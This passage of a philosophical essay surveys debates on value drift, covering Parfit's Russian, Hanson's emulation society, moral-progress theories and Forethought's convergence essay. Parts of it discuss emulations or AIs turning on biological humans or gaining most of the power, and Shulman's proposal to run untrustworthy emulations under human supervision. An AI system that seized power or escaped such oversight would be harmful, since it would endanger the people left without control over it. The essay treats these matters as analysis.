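People today disagree about some of the things that are supposed to make value fragile, such as boredom and contact with reality. Carlsmith says several of his friends would be content with a future that repeats the best experiences forever, or with life in an experience machine. If Yudkowsky is right that boredom and contact with reality matter, Carlsmith's friends are hardly better custodians of the future than a "paperclipper", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

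Perhaps they would come to agree with Yudkowsky after enough reflection. Carlsmith calls this convergence a "strong, convenient, and thus-far-undefended empirical hypothesis". False beliefs tend to produce failed predictions, which help to correct them, but values aren't corrected in the same way. Yudkowsky uses this to explain why an AI that reflected on its goals might end up with terrible ones, and Carlsmith asks why it wouldn't apply to humans too. For instance, classical utilitarians want as much happiness as possible, and negative utilitarians want as little suffering as possible. The two groups think alike and read the same blogs, but with unlimited power one would fill the universe with bliss and the other might prefer it empty.

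Carlsmith follows the reasoning to an absurd conclusion. If every small difference in values is ruinous, you can't trust anyone else with the future, or even yourself tomorrow, because you might read a book or fall in love in the meantime. He doesn't attribute this position to Yudkowsky, and he thinks a great many people would make a far better future than a paperclip-maximizing AI would.

Present disagreements can also serve as a rough scale for drift. If values in 2400 differ from ours only as much as one neighbour's differ from another's today, it would be odd to call the drift a catastrophe but the neighbours' differences normal. However, drift may not stay within this range. Neighbours have similar brains and mostly need the same things, which might not be true of emulations after centuries of editing. This is a good reason to worry about large changes, but anyone who worries only about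 those has given up the claim that any departure from our values is a serious loss.

Combining everyone's values does not remove the problem. Yudkowsky considers a case in which only 20% of people are kind, or would become kind after extrapolation. The other 80% might approve a rule that let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. He admits that his proposal could have this result. He thinks the programmers could refuse to run the system, or switch it off before it took effect, but should not rig it to give the answers they prefer. Someone who wants the standard to rule out torture, whatever humanity would decide, must base it on something narrower than humanity's values.

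### The Russian's promise

Even if people agreed on a set of values, those values might have no authority over people who later stopped holding them. Parfit imagines a nineteenth-century Russian socialist who will inherit vast estates in a few years. He intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows his ideals may fade. He signs a document that will give the land away automatically unless his wife agrees to revoke it, and makes her promise never to agree, even if he begs her to. He tells her his ideals are essential to him, and that if he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist. In middle age, he asks her to revoke the document.

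Usually the person who received a promise can release the person who made it. You might refuse cigarettes to a smoker who had made you promise to withhold them, because addiction clouds his judgment, but the middle-aged Russian is thinking clearly. Parfit suggests that his wife may still consider herself bound. On the theory he is exploring, personal identity consists of psychological links that vary in strength, so it resembles a nation's identity over time. She may think that she made her promise to a young man who no longer exists, and that her husband can't release her from it, just as no one could release her from a promise to a dying man to help his children once he had died.

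Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, argues that the same theory defeats the young man's plan, although the example seems to favour the fixed standard because the earlier values win. Parfit also finds it plausible that people can bind only their present selves by a promise. If the middle-aged man is someone else, the young man has signed away another person's inheritance. The wife has presumably changed in twenty years too, so she may have no duty to keep a promise that a younger woman made. Beck adds that she may no longer be a wife, because marriage vows end with the death of a spouse. The husband has lost his socialism but kept many of his memories and traits, so perhaps he can release her from the promise to some extent.

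Parfit compares the successive selves in one life to successive generations, and observes that most of us don't think our commitments bind our children. If the comparison holds, then as our descendants' values move further from ours, we have more to regret by our own standard but a weaker claim to bind them. *How should we treat our future selves?* defends the related view that, within one life, a later self has a claim to pursue her own principles, and her earlier self has a duty to preserve the conditions she would need to pursue any principles at all.

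The question of authority affects what people may do to prevent drift, but not whether they have reason to regret it as a loss. A father may think his daughter's conversion to another religion is terrible and still accept that he has no right to prevent it. The young Russian wanted the peasants to have land, and if his older self keeps it, they will go without, whoever was entitled to decide.

With emulation, the young socialist in Parfit's example might survive as a saved copy. His wife could run the copy and ask whether he released her from her promise. He would presumably say no, and two men with the same childhood would then want different things done with the same land.

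### Keeping what we already value

Someone could also regret drift without having a complete standard for judging the future. In lectures at Oxford in 2015, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argued that our concern for future generations depends on a conservative disposition, meaning a wish to preserve what we value, not a political position. He distinguished valuing something from believing that it is valuable. A woman may accept that many antique rugs are valuable but be attached only to the one that has been in her family for generations. She would be upset if it burned, and she has reasons to look after it that she doesn't have for other rugs.

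Scheffler builds on the work of G. A. Cohen, who defended a bias in favour of valuable things that already exist. Suppose we could either add something worth 5 units to the world without destroying anything, or add something worth 10 by destroying something else worth 5. The total rises by 5 either way, so someone who cares only about the total would be indifferent. Cohen would choose the first option because it preserves what we already have.

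This gives us a reason to regret the disappearance of friendship, say, even if our descendants replaced it with something equally good. It also helps explain why the promise of a replacement comforts us so little. Scheffler thinks we can value only what we are acquainted with, and nobody is acquainted with an ideal that doesn't exist yet. He answers a possible charge of status quo bias by saying that some forms of it are perfectly rational. He also allows that conservatives can welcome new things.

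Other considerations can outweigh this reason, as in the case of slave owners, who were attached to their way of life too. The reason also does not favour our values permanently. Once our descendants had lived with their own ideals for a few centuries, the same disposition would give them reason to preserve those ideals, and they might feel no attachment to ours.

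## Hanson's view that descendants' different values should be accepted

Robin Hanson expects our descendants to care about very different things from us, and he thinks we should let them, though he does not claim that their values will be better than ours. He argues that values have always drifted, that we are here because our ancestors didn't prevent it, and that emulations and other artificial minds would speed up the drift without making it a new kind of problem.

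### Drift as the normal condition

In his 2018 blog post *On Value Drift*, Hanson says the history of values looks like a random walk, with steps in unpredictable directions and no obvious limit to the total distance. According to notes on a later talk, the Foresight Institute's *Value Drift & Paretotropism*, he thinks that what people usually call their values is much looser than what decision theorists mean by the word. It includes factional loyalties and symbols that groups rally around, and these can change within a lifetime. Drift sounds alarming under the decision theorists' definition, which treats values as fixed while beliefs change with the evidence.

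In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz paraphrases three conversations in which critics pressed Hanson on this. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz suggested that most people from the past would approve of most modern attitudes after some reflection. Hanson listed things that would bother them: we no longer worship their gods or respect family lineages, we talk back to our elders, and we put romance ahead of duty to family. The AI researcher Katja Grace suggested that a core of values, such as caring about happiness, has stayed the same while customs changed. Hanson replied that ancient people didn't care much about happiness compared to us.

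How far values have moved depends partly on how abstractly we describe them. You might not mind if a song disappears as long as people still like hip hop, or if hip hop disappears as long as they still like music. You might even accept the end of music if people enjoyed something else that was complex, difficult and expressive. Hanson knows of no principle for deciding how abstract the description should be. Grace answered that people have a reason to preserve whatever they value. That works for someone who knows whether she cares about hip hop in particular or music in general, but many people have never had to decide.

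In *On Value Drift*, Hanson also argues that human culture is already so flexible that people can hold a very wide range of values. Emulations would inherit this flexibility, and direct changes to their brains might increase it. Other artificial minds could in principle have any values, but Hanson expects the early ones to stay fairly close to human values because they will work alongside people or in jobs that people used to do. He therefore sees no reason for someone who worries about value drift to worry about machines in particular.

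Machines would speed up value drift. The world economy now doubles about every 15 years, and Hanson thinks an emulation economy might double every month. If values drift by a certain amount with each doubling, the drift from twenty doublings would take 300 years at the present rate but only 20 months at the faster one. Someone who discounts the future by 1% a year gives the world 300 years from now 5% of the weight she gives the present, but she gives the world 20 months from now 98%. The same drift would therefore matter to her almost twenty times as much if it happened at the faster rate. Hanson thinks altruists should discount by how much the world changes rather than by how many years pass.

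That may be right for someone who cares only about where drift leads, but speed also affects how much say people have along the way. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson told Hanson that people can accept a change of 1% per generation even if the eventual result is very different. An abrupt replacement worries him more, partly because people would have less chance to influence what comes next.

Garfinkel accepts much of this. Like Assadi, he cites farming as a change that nobody chose, and he doubts that any generation can choose its future while competition or random drift is strong. But he doesn't think human values would drift arbitrarily far without new technology, because human biology creates at least a strong bias towards certain values. Other kinds of mind need not share that bias.

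A bias of this kind would greatly limit drift in the long run. Suppose a society's values move one unit up or down at random in each generation. After n generations, their typical distance from the start is √n, which is 10 units after 100 generations and 100 units after 10,000. Now suppose human nature also pulls them a tenth of the way back each generation. Their typical distance then never exceeds 1/√(1 − 0.9²), or about 2.3 units. After ten generations the two distances are 3.2 and 2.2 units, so a couple of centuries of evidence would barely distinguish the two cases.

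Emulations would start with human brains, and therefore with human biases. Garfinkel's objection is therefore weak when applied to the first emulations, but it becomes stronger as people edit them. If editing weakened the pull from a tenth to a hundredth, the limit would rise from 2.3 units to about 7, and removing the pull entirely would remove the limit. Hanson mentions brain modification as another source of flexibility, but it could also remove whatever has kept human values within bounds so far.

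### The society of *The Age of Em*

Hanson describes one possible set of descendants in detail in his 2016 book *The Age of Em*. The book assumes that emulation arrives before other kinds of human-level AI. AI has since advanced much faster than emulation, so this order now looks unlikely. Hanson expected the book to be a useful guide to at least 30% of future situations if its main assumptions were true, and to at least 10% after allowing for the chance that they were not.

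In *Book Review*, a long and mostly admiring essay, the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2016) explains how the society would work. A firm that needs a thousand programmers could find one who is brilliant and hard-working and copy her a thousand times. Most of the trillions of emulations would therefore be copies of a few exceptional people. The copies of one person would form a "copy clan", which could manage money, take legal responsibility and send representatives into politics. Wages would fall to the cost of the hardware, for the reasons Bostrom gives, while biological humans would earn nothing from work but become very rich from what they own.

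Many copies would live for only an hour or so. Hanson cites research showing that people lose about 0.1% of their mental performance with each minute of work and regain 1% with each minute of rest. They therefore need to rest for about a tenth of the working day, with no more than an hour or two between breaks. He infers that employers would design many tasks to take about an hour and make a separate copy, which he calls a spur, for each one. Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who gets one good night's sleep. The hospital saves her in that state, runs a copy until it tires, lets it finish the operation, deletes it and starts another. A firm could also give one emulation a holiday every day and make a thousand copies of it each morning to work until they are deleted. Although 99.9% of the workforce would be at work, every worker would remember a life of constant holidays.

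Most people today would see deletion as death. Hanson expects emulations to take it more lightly, because their other copies would carry on. At least a few people would feel this way from the start and would volunteer for short tasks, so employers would copy them. The population could lose its fear of deletion through selection alone.

Hanson expects other norms to change because poverty would return. In his account, farming replaced forager values with ones that stressed hierarchy, authority and obedience. As people have grown richer over the past few centuries, they have partly returned to forager values. They obey their bosses at work, but at home they prefer democracy, travel, art and looser sexual morals. Emulations on subsistence wages would have values closer to those of farmers. Alexander notes that they would be less open-minded and progressive than we are.

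This forecast is hard to reconcile with the idea that values drift in a random walk. If poverty reliably brings back farmers' norms, then values depend on circumstances, and someone who knows the circumstances can partly predict the values. The forecast also implies that drift need not lead to unfamiliar values, since an eighteenth-century farmer might find the emulations' morals more familiar than ours.

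### Would such lives be worth living?

*Alexander on Age of Em* quotes at length Alexander's doubt that emulation society would stop changing at the point Hanson's book describes. Alexander borrows the idea of an "Ascended Economy" from the writer Nick Land. In such an economy, human workers, investors and consumers are replaced with something more efficient until no humans are left in it. He thinks emulations would move towards this in stages, perhaps having leisure at first and then losing it. Engineers would soon remove their interest in sex, and stimulants would keep them from thinking about anything but the task in front of them. By then, he thinks, there would be almost no interesting difference between a world of emulations and a world of machines.

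Hanson thinks Alexander undervalues work. He points out that Alexander himself writes long, careful essays on top of a demanding full-time job, and argues that employers in an emulation economy would want many copies of him much as he is. Hanson also says that most of the people we admire are workaholics, so he doesn't see why we should find no value in emulations who live the same way.

He also doubts that mindless workers would be the most productive. People who take breaks get more done, even when they are well motivated. A wandering mind may notice a problem that a focused one misses, and workers who build good relationships often do better than those who stick to their immediate tasks. Love and sex help people form such relationships. These habits evolved because they were useful, so Hanson expects employers to adapt them to new purposes before discarding them.

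Hanson's point about workaholics is a good answer to the view that only leisure makes life worthwhile. But the workaholics we admire mostly chose their work, and they don't repeat the same hour of it forever. His point about productivity is harder to rely on. A reader of his post observes that improving a single emulation would be enough for its copies to take over an industry. If the new version did the same work with 10% less computing power, every firm would want it and its designer could live off the licence fees, so many people would look for such improvements. Hanson limits his claim to the early part of the period and says he can't offer long-term assurances, so he and Alexander may disagree more about how soon the change would come than about whether it would.

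The economist Bryan Caplan raises different objections on Econlib (2016). He doubts that emulations would be conscious, and says that if they were, their lives would be hard or even hellish. He also expects employers to choose robot-like people to copy, which would make it silly to discuss emulations' love lives. He thinks Hanson assumes throughout that emulations are as human as we are. According to Caplan, a neutral author would have spent about half the book on biological humans, but Hanson spends about 2% of it on them.

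Caplan thinks that if emulations were psychologically human, they would probably do terrible things to the biological humans who owned most of the wealth but contributed nothing. An emulation running at a thousand times human speed would experience almost three years in a day, and a thousand emulation generations would pass in one human generation. If the risk of war were only 0.1% per emulation generation, the risk per human generation would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. Caplan expects the risk to rise over time, as emulations develop their own identity.

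Hanson answers fears of this kind in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, 2023). Working adults today could kill all retired people and take their property, but they don't. Economists explain this mainly by the threat of punishment and disapproval, and by the fear that anyone who starts such a grab might be the target of the next one. On this view, peace does not require the two sides to share values. But workers also expect to retire, whereas emulations would not expect to become biological humans, so emulations would have less reason to protect humans than workers have to protect retirees.

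### How much change Hanson would accept

In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, Hanson says we should accept changes in digital minds' values that are roughly similar, in style and degree, to the changes biological humans would have gone through without digital minds. Suppose our biological descendants would have abandoned marriage over the next thousand years. If emulations abandon it within three years, Hanson thinks we have no more reason to object than we would have had to our biological descendants doing so.

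The rule does not cover changes that biological humans would never have made, but nobody can observe what biological humans would have done. Hanson believes human values could go almost anywhere, so he would allow a very wide range of changes. Garfinkel could accept the same rule but allow a much narrower range, because he believes biology constrains human values.

Hanson opposes strict controls on digital minds partly because they might amount to slavery and keep those minds from forming cultures of their own. He also hopes that such cultures, under stronger selection than ours, might correct what he calls cultural drift.

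Hanson would not welcome every outcome. Mowshowitz asked him how bad artificial descendants would have to be for him to wish nobody had created them. In Lantz's paraphrase, Hanson said they would have to be bad enough that he preferred a future in which humanity lived on for some number of years and then died out. He would be disappointed if the descendants made nothing complex and the universe was uniform to the horizon, but he thinks competition is very unlikely to lead there. So he has a fixed standard, although it is much less demanding than Yudkowsky's.

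### The charge of treating descendants as outsiders

Hanson thinks many people who want to control the values of artificial minds are "othering" those minds, singling them out for suspicion, exclusion or domination because they seem different. According to Lantz, Hanson told Mowshowitz that people accept that their grandchildren will have different values and practices but demand far more conformity from AIs. His criticism should apply even more strongly to people who "other" emulations, because he considers emulations far more human than other kinds of AI.

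Hanson makes the case most fully in *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023). He uses "genes" to mean whatever parts of us shape our own and our descendants' behaviour, and he thinks most of these have been in culture, not DNA, for at least ten thousand years. People are now giving AIs a tendency to express and value things like laughter, friendship, art, law and liberty. AIs that help build later AIs will tend to pass these on, so AIs will be our descendants in this sense. Natural selection favours creatures that promote their descendants, even very different ones, so Hanson calls fighting them an evolutionary mistake.

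To illustrate the mistake, Hanson imagines someone who wants to stop anyone leaving Earth because people in space might outnumber and dominate those who stayed. Taking sides might make sense once both groups exist, but nobody lives in space yet. The first people to go will be descendants of people on Earth, so keeping everyone at home does nothing for anyone's lineage. He thinks the same is true of biological and artificial minds.

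The analogy shows that "us against them" is a strange way to think about minds we have yet to create, but it gives less support to the claim that we should want them to exist. By Hanson's standard, a man who ignores sperm banks is also making an evolutionary mistake, and few people think he should feel bad about it. The argument also assumes that artificial minds will inherit our culture. If their values drift until nothing we care about is left, they will no longer carry our "genes" in Hanson's sense, and selection gives us no reason to favour them.

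Carlsmith, in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*, takes the charge seriously but rejects much of it. He reconstructs it as the argument that people fear future AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill everyone or create a worthless future. According to this argument, neither belief is true, so the greater fear is just arbitrary favouritism.

Carlsmith thinks Hanson hasn't shown that the beliefs are false. Training AIs to fit into a human economy does not guarantee that they will have human-like values, and laws that protect people today might not protect them once AIs have most of the power. Some differences justify fear. If Bob likes murder and is about to become powerful, trying to stop him isn't bigotry. Everyone has to treat some differences as morally important, or they couldn't explain why a person may own a laptop but not a slave.

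He is more interested in Hanson's claim that future humans will have very different values too. If our descendants would drift without AI until they created a world we would find worthless even after full reflection, anyone who cares about the future would have a reason to exert more control over human descendants, not less over artificial ones.

Hanson's supporters might answer that we are glad the ancient Greeks didn't control our values. Carlsmith replies that this proves little, because almost anyone is glad that the process that created them didn't produce someone with different values instead. Beings who wanted to maximise suffering would be just as glad that we had let them come into existence. Carlsmith would rather ask whether the Greeks, on reflection, would be glad that they hadn't made us more Greek. If Aristotle would have come to see that slavery is wrong, preventing its abolition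 would have been a mistake by his own standards.

Hanson can't give this answer, because he thinks argument has rarely been an important cause of changes in values. He seems to think that the Greeks would be horrified by us even on reflection, and that we should follow their example and leave our descendants alone. Carlsmith asks why that would be good.

Hanson could still defend leaving our descendants alone as a matter of fairness. Each generation gets to choose what it becomes, and in return it doesn't bind the next. The principle is reasonable, and a father who respects his daughter's conversion follows something like it. But it concerns what we may do to our descendants, not whether we would lose something if their values changed, and Hanson needs a further argument to persuade people who think we would.

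Carlsmith also denies that shaping future values is the same as brainwashing. In his example, a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Sally, who wants only paperclips. If you push the boulder towards another button that creates Bill, who has ordinary moral principles, you haven't altered Sally's mind, because she never existed. He adds that AI training raises more serious worries about brainwashing, since it does not create a finished mind from scratch. Emulations raise these worries even more sharply, because the first one would be a copy of someone who already had a life and opinions. If engineers stopped it from changing its mind, they would be controlling an existing person.

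## The view that changed values are often better values

Some people claim that our descendants' values will be better than ours. They think many past changes in values were improvements, and that we should want more of them. If Europeans in 1700 had been able to fix their values permanently, people would probably still be buying and selling slaves, fathers and husbands would still treat women as property, and nearly everyone would still condemn love between two men or two women. Hanson would also let our descendants depart from our values, but he doesn't claim that theirs will be better.

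Fixing values even earlier would have been worse. The philosopher Philip Kitcher (2012), in *Précis of The Ethical Project*, mentions an early form of the law of retaliation under which, if a man killed someone else's child, his own child was killed. Later societies punished the killer instead.

We have no good reason to think that our generation has corrected every moral mistake. In *Outsiders*, Peter Singer observes that thinkers in many times and places found it obvious that they owed more to people of their own race or religion, while few ethicists today find this obvious. He concludes that we shouldn't accept special duties to fellow citizens just because they seem obvious to us.

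This is a strong argument against freezing values now, but it doesn't show that values will improve if we leave them alone. To expect that, we need to know what caused past improvements and whether the cause will last.

### How values might improve

In *The Expanding Circle* (1981), Singer argues that altruism began as an inherited drive to protect relatives and neighbours, and that reasoning turned it into an ethic people choose, which covers more and more beings. Hanno Sauer, in *Moral Teleology* (2023), describes one way this can happen. Someone who thinks it is wrong to hurt his neighbours because they feel pain, and then learns that foreigners feel pain just as they do, needs some other justification for hurting foreigners. Sauer accepts that someone who says outright that only his own group matters isn't contradicting himself, so this kind of reasoning won't persuade him. Still, emulations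 could reason as well as their originals, and for much longer, so Singer's mechanism should also work in emulations.

Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell, in *The Evolution of Moral Progress* (2018), think moral progress depends on circumstances as well as reasoning. They want to explain the growth of "inclusivist" moralities, which grant moral standing regardless of race, nationality, species or usefulness to the group. Some conservatives argue that evolution made humans too tribal for such moralities to last. Buchanan and Powell reply that tribalism is a conditional response. People become hostile to outsiders when they detect signs of disease, violence or competition from other groups, and can be more open in safer conditions. Buchanan and Powell therefore call inclusive morality a "luxury good".

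Safety makes improvement possible, but the improvement itself comes from what they call open-ended normativity, the ability to examine the norms we follow, change them and act on the new ones. In his review of the book, the philosopher Allan Gibbard agrees that this ability matters but points out that people could change their norms in many ways, some of them bad. The theory doesn't yet explain why people find one moral thought convincing and not another.

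The theory also predicts that people become less inclusive when they feel threatened, even if the threat is imaginary. Emulations earning subsistence wages could therefore lose inclusive values, which fits Hanson's forecast that poverty would bring back farmers' norms. However, emulations would never be hungry or catch an infection, so a copied human brain might not react as if it were in danger. Buchanan and Powell (2016), in *Toward a Naturalistic Theory of Moral Progress*, also say that people pick up the relevant cues while they are growing up. An emulation of an adult who had a safe childhood might therefore stay tolerant for some time.

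Kitcher compares ethics to a technology. Our ancestors lived in small groups and cared about each other only up to a point. When one member ignored another's wishes, which Kitcher calls an altruism failure, the group often had to spend a long time making peace after a fight. People agreed on rules to prevent this, and the rules created new problems that required more rules, much as cars created a need for traffic lights. On this account, progress means solving such problems more fully, and ethics, like transport, has no perfect final system to approach.

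Kitcher's main example is John Woolman, an eighteenth-century Quaker whose employer asked him to draw up a contract for the sale of an enslaved woman. Woolman wrote the contract but felt uneasy afterwards. He spent years discussing slavery with other Quakers and with its defenders, and became one of its best-known opponents. In Kitcher's account, a long and unfair conversation, which excluded the slaves, eventually persuaded people that ignoring slaves' wishes was an altruism failure. Kitcher finds no moment at which Woolman discovered that slavery was wrong, as Röntgen discovered X-rays by seeing a screen glow.

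In *Moral Progress* (2021), Kitcher turns this into a method, which Kellogg's (2022) review of the book sets out in 11 principles. Under this method, people should settle moral problems through conversations that represent everyone affected, use the best available information and require participants to engage with each other's perspectives. A change counts as progress if people would keep it through an indefinite series of such conversations.

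One objection is that the powerless have usually had to fight for their gains. When Virginia Minor tried to register to vote in St. Louis in 1872, nobody invited her to discuss the matter, and the Supreme Court declined to read "all persons" in the Constitution as giving women the vote. Kellogg says Kitcher regards such exclusion as a correctable error that needlessly slowed progress. This seems a fair answer to the question of whether votes for women were an improvement, since an improvement can come about by force. It is less reassuring about the future, because some of those who need help can't fight for it.

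*Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay from the research organisation Forethought, gives chickens as an example, since they can't strike or protest. It adds that people could design digital minds that enjoy servitude and never complain. This is a difficulty for Kitcher's method, which relies mostly on complaints to show where a moral problem might lie. Under his first principle, someone's resentment is enough to make a situation problematic at first sight, but if employers copied only willing workers, they would have no resentful workers. His tenth principle helps a little, because under it societies should periodically check whether they are wrongly limiting what some groups may aspire to, even when nobody has complained.

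Sauer doubts that progress is the same as solving problems. Under one ancient reading of the law of retaliation, a man whose daughter had been raped could have the rapist's daughter raped in return. Sauer asks what problem people solved by punishing only the rapist, apart from the problem that the older practice was wrong. But elsewhere in his book he supplies an answer, which is that punishing only the offender deters crime better because he can't shift the punishment onto his family.

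### What would make a change an improvement?

Moral realists think some values are correct whatever anyone thinks of them, so people can discover moral truths. Anti-realists think there are no such truths. They can call a change an improvement only by standards that somebody holds or would endorse. The mechanisms above don't settle which view is right. Lewens (2019), in *The Progress of Moral Evolution*, thinks Buchanan and Powell exaggerate how far their theory commits them to a form of realism.

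Some moral realists cite history as evidence. According to Sauer, the philosopher Michael Huemer points to a decline in slavery, torture and discrimination over about three centuries, which is too fast for genetic evolution to explain. Huemer thinks the least biased people in each generation came closer to the moral truth and were influential enough to bring others with them. Sauer objects that humans could reason, and influential people argued against bias, long before the decline began. He prefers a cultural explanation in which the medieval church's rules on marriage broke up clans and made Europeans more used to cooperating with strangers. If he is right, the trend would have happened even if there were no moral truths to find.

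Suppose that emulations come to see nothing wrong with deleting a copy once it is tired. A moral realist should treat our horror as some evidence that they are wrong, but not as proof, because many people in 1800 were just as horrified by interracial marriage. The emulations might have discovered that deleting one copy among many isn't a death, or they might have lost sight of the fact that it is. A realist should therefore ask why they changed their minds. In Hanson's account, employers copy the few people who never minded deletion. That would happen whether or not deletion was wrong, so the emulations' calm would not be evidence for either side.

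Anti-realists can't say that the emulations have discovered something in this sense. A future that repels you is worse by your present desires, though it might not be by the desires you would have after reflection. Only your own reflection would count, not the emulations' approval, even if they had thought about it for a thousand years.

Kitcher's position is between these two. He calls a moral statement true if people would keep the rule it expresses through all further progress, and he expects a few vague statements to qualify, such as "it is wrong to start violence." He thinks rival traditions might each progress forever without agreeing on other matters. If we and the emulations belonged to two such traditions, neither side would be right about those matters.

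### Does every history look like progress from its end?

We judge the past by values that we got from it, so history would seem to have been moving towards us even if values had changed completely at random. If they had followed the random walk that Hanson describes, moving one unit per generation, people a hundred generations back would typically seem 10 units wrong to today's historians, people twenty-five generations back 5 units, and people four generations back only 2. The historians would see a long approach to the truth that sped up towards the end, while the people at the start, judging by their own values, would have seen the same changes as a long decline.

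Sauer answers that we also judge old science and mathematics by present standards, because we have no others. This is true, but a badly designed bridge will fall down whatever its engineer believes. We would need a similar check on values.

His other answer is better. If a society of chess players became poker players overnight, it would be arbitrary for them to call poker the better game. But suppose some of the chess players complained about the rules, tried a few from poker, kept the ones that worked for more people, and found their neighbours copying them. The new rules would then have come from dissatisfaction with the old ones, which looks like learning.

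This suggests judging a change by how it came about, using criteria that both sides could accept beforehand. One criterion is whether the old value relied on a factual mistake, as it did for slave owners who believed that black people were not fully human. Even a defender of slavery in 1750 could have agreed that false beliefs are a bad basis for any institution.

A related sign is that people must be deceived before they will return to the old values. Buchanan and Powell describe a manual that told teachers in Nazi Germany to teach the Golden Rule but make clear that it applied only to "racial comrades". The teachers also had to persuade children that Jews were dangerous and less than human. They needed these lies only because the children already tended to think that other people matter.

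Imitation is a weaker sign that changed values are better. Sauer gives the example of Magdeburg, a German town whose laws no longer held a father responsible for a murder committed by his son. More than 80 other cities copied its charter, laws and institutions over the next few centuries, presumably in many cases because people could see that Magdeburg was doing well. But people may imitate a successful practice without being better off for it. Farming also spread widely, although it left early farmers hungrier and sicker.

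These signs are good evidence that abolition was an improvement, but much weaker evidence about changes that didn't depend on a mistake of fact. Forethought points out that by the standards of total utilitarians, who want as much wellbeing as possible, the shift to smaller families may have been an enormous loss. If American women had never averaged fewer than four children, the country might now have more than a billion people, most of them presumably glad to be alive. Factory farming, which did not exist in 1900, kills more than 70 billion land animals a year.

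Even if values really have improved, they might not keep improving. Forethought suggests that liberal values may have spread because they happened to suit industrial economies, or because countries that trade with each other have reasons to conform. Either cause could disappear once human labour is no longer worth anything.

### Would free reflection bring people together?

Someone who accepts all this might still hope that people with good information, and as long as they liked to think, would come to agree on what is best. Forethought thinks it unlikely, even in favourable conditions, that most people with power would both reach an accurate view of what makes the future good and want to act on it.

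According to the paper, present agreement is a poor guide to future agreement because people mostly agree about things that are useful for many purposes, such as health and wealth. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks only satisfying preferences matters would both cure malaria. With far more power, the first might turn people into blissful beings with hardly any preferences, which the second would consider close to worthless. People may also agree because they were pressured to conform. The president of the Mormon Church announced a revelation against polygamy in 1890, after intense pressure from the American government, and most Mormons now disapprove of it.

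People also haven't reflected for very long. Forethought compares them to walkers who set out from the same spot in slightly different directions and are still close together after ten metres, but far apart after a hundred miles. Emulation could make people's values diverge much more, since some people might upload themselves and then alter their minds in many different ways.

Sauer seems to disagree, because he thinks nearly everyone already shares the same basic values. But the two sides may be describing values at different levels of detail. Two people can agree that fairness and happiness matter and still want very different futures. Suppose people have to get ten separate questions right for the future to be nearly as good as possible, and two people who reflect carefully have an 80% chance of agreeing on each. If the chances are independent, they will agree on all ten only 11% of the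 time.

Forethought argues that moral realism would not solve the problem. If there is a correct morality, it would probably strike most people as strange, and they might accept it without acting on it, just as many people believe they should give more to charity but don't. If believing it did force them to act, they might avoid learning about it. If there are no moral truths, agreement is even less likely, because people would start from different values and also disagree about how to reflect, including how much weight to give their first intuitions and how far they were willing to move from their present values.

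AI advisers could correct many factual mistakes and errors of logic, but people might not want their advice. You may suspect that years of moral reflection would lead you to stop spending money on birthday presents for your partner, but still buy one. Greater wealth would not necessarily make people more generous either. Forethought estimates that billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth at a 5% return, and that they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of that amount.

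Many people hope that humans would converge with each other even if aliens and AIs would not. Forethought thinks this is less likely than either very broad convergence or almost none. Shared human preferences are too vague to lead everyone to the same detailed conclusions. People would converge only because of something that could persuade any kind of mind, such as much stronger arguments for the correct view. If so, keeping emulations psychologically human would not be enough to keep their values in agreement with ours.

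Forethought puts more hope in trade. If most people wanted a comfortable version of ordinary life and a minority wanted as much happiness as possible, the majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies. Both would get nearly everything they wanted without agreeing about what is valuable. The philosopher William MacAskill, who co-wrote the essay, once thought that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, was less than 1% of what it could be. He has since raised the figure to between 5% and 10% because of considerations like these. Trade is less promising when both sides want as many resources as they can get, and threats could ruin it. Someone who cared nothing for animals could threaten to mistreat vast numbers of them unless people who did care gave up what they owned.

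## Would emulated minds keep the values of the people they copy?

A perfect emulation would start with the original's values. If a woman loves her children and hates cruelty, her copy will too. This doesn't guarantee that the copy will treat anyone well. A copy of a selfish man would be just as selfish, and would look after itself instead of him. *3. Uploading*, a post in a series on AI and ethics, warns that uploads would care no more about each other's interests than people do now, and gives the example of one with Stalin's morals.

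An emulation's values could differ from those of the person it copies because of mistakes in the copying, a new body, a very long life or deliberate improvements. Employers could also shift the values of the whole population by choosing whom to copy.

### Mistakes in the copy

A copying mistake would be most dangerous if it changed an emulation's motives but left it able to work, because nobody would run one that couldn't do anything. Frontotemporal dementia, which mainly destroys tissue in the frontal lobes and the front of the temporal lobes, shows that motives can fail before memory does. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense* (2013), about half of patients behave sociopathically. They lose empathy and break social rules they used to follow, often early in the illness, while their memory and sense of direction hold up relatively well.

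Researchers have given such patients moral dilemmas and stories about accidents and failed attempts to hurt someone. *Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a 2026 systematic review, finds that patients with the behavioural form of the disease are consistently more willing to harm one person to save several. They often judge accidental harm to be intentional and attempted harm to be permissible. Brain scans link their reduced concern for others to shrinkage in regions including the orbitofrontal cortex and the amygdala.

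Not all of this is a change in values. A patient who thinks an accident was deliberate may be bad at reading other people's intentions. Someone who would sacrifice one stranger to save five might feel too little for the one or care a great deal about the five. Theories of moral thinking usually assume that these patients feel too little. Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023) set out to test that assumption in *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, a qualitative study of how patients reason.

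The evidence from dementia applies only partly to emulations. Dementia kills cells in particular places, whereas scanning errors might be scattered at random and largely cancel out. A systematic error would be more worrying. If modellers misunderstood how one chemical messenger works, they would make the same mistake throughout the brain, and the emulation might be quick and articulate but indifferent to its family. It might not notice the change, just as people with frontotemporal dementia often lose awareness of how they are behaving.

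Somebody might run such an emulation anyway. Shulman (2012), in *Could we use untrustworthy human brain emulations to make trustworthy ones?*, suggests that the first emulations might resemble amnesiacs with brain damage whom engineers have gradually altered to work better. A business or government that waited for trustworthy emulations could lose an enormous advantage to one that didn't. He proposes using the flawed emulations to make better ones under close human supervision, even though this would slow them down.

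### A new body

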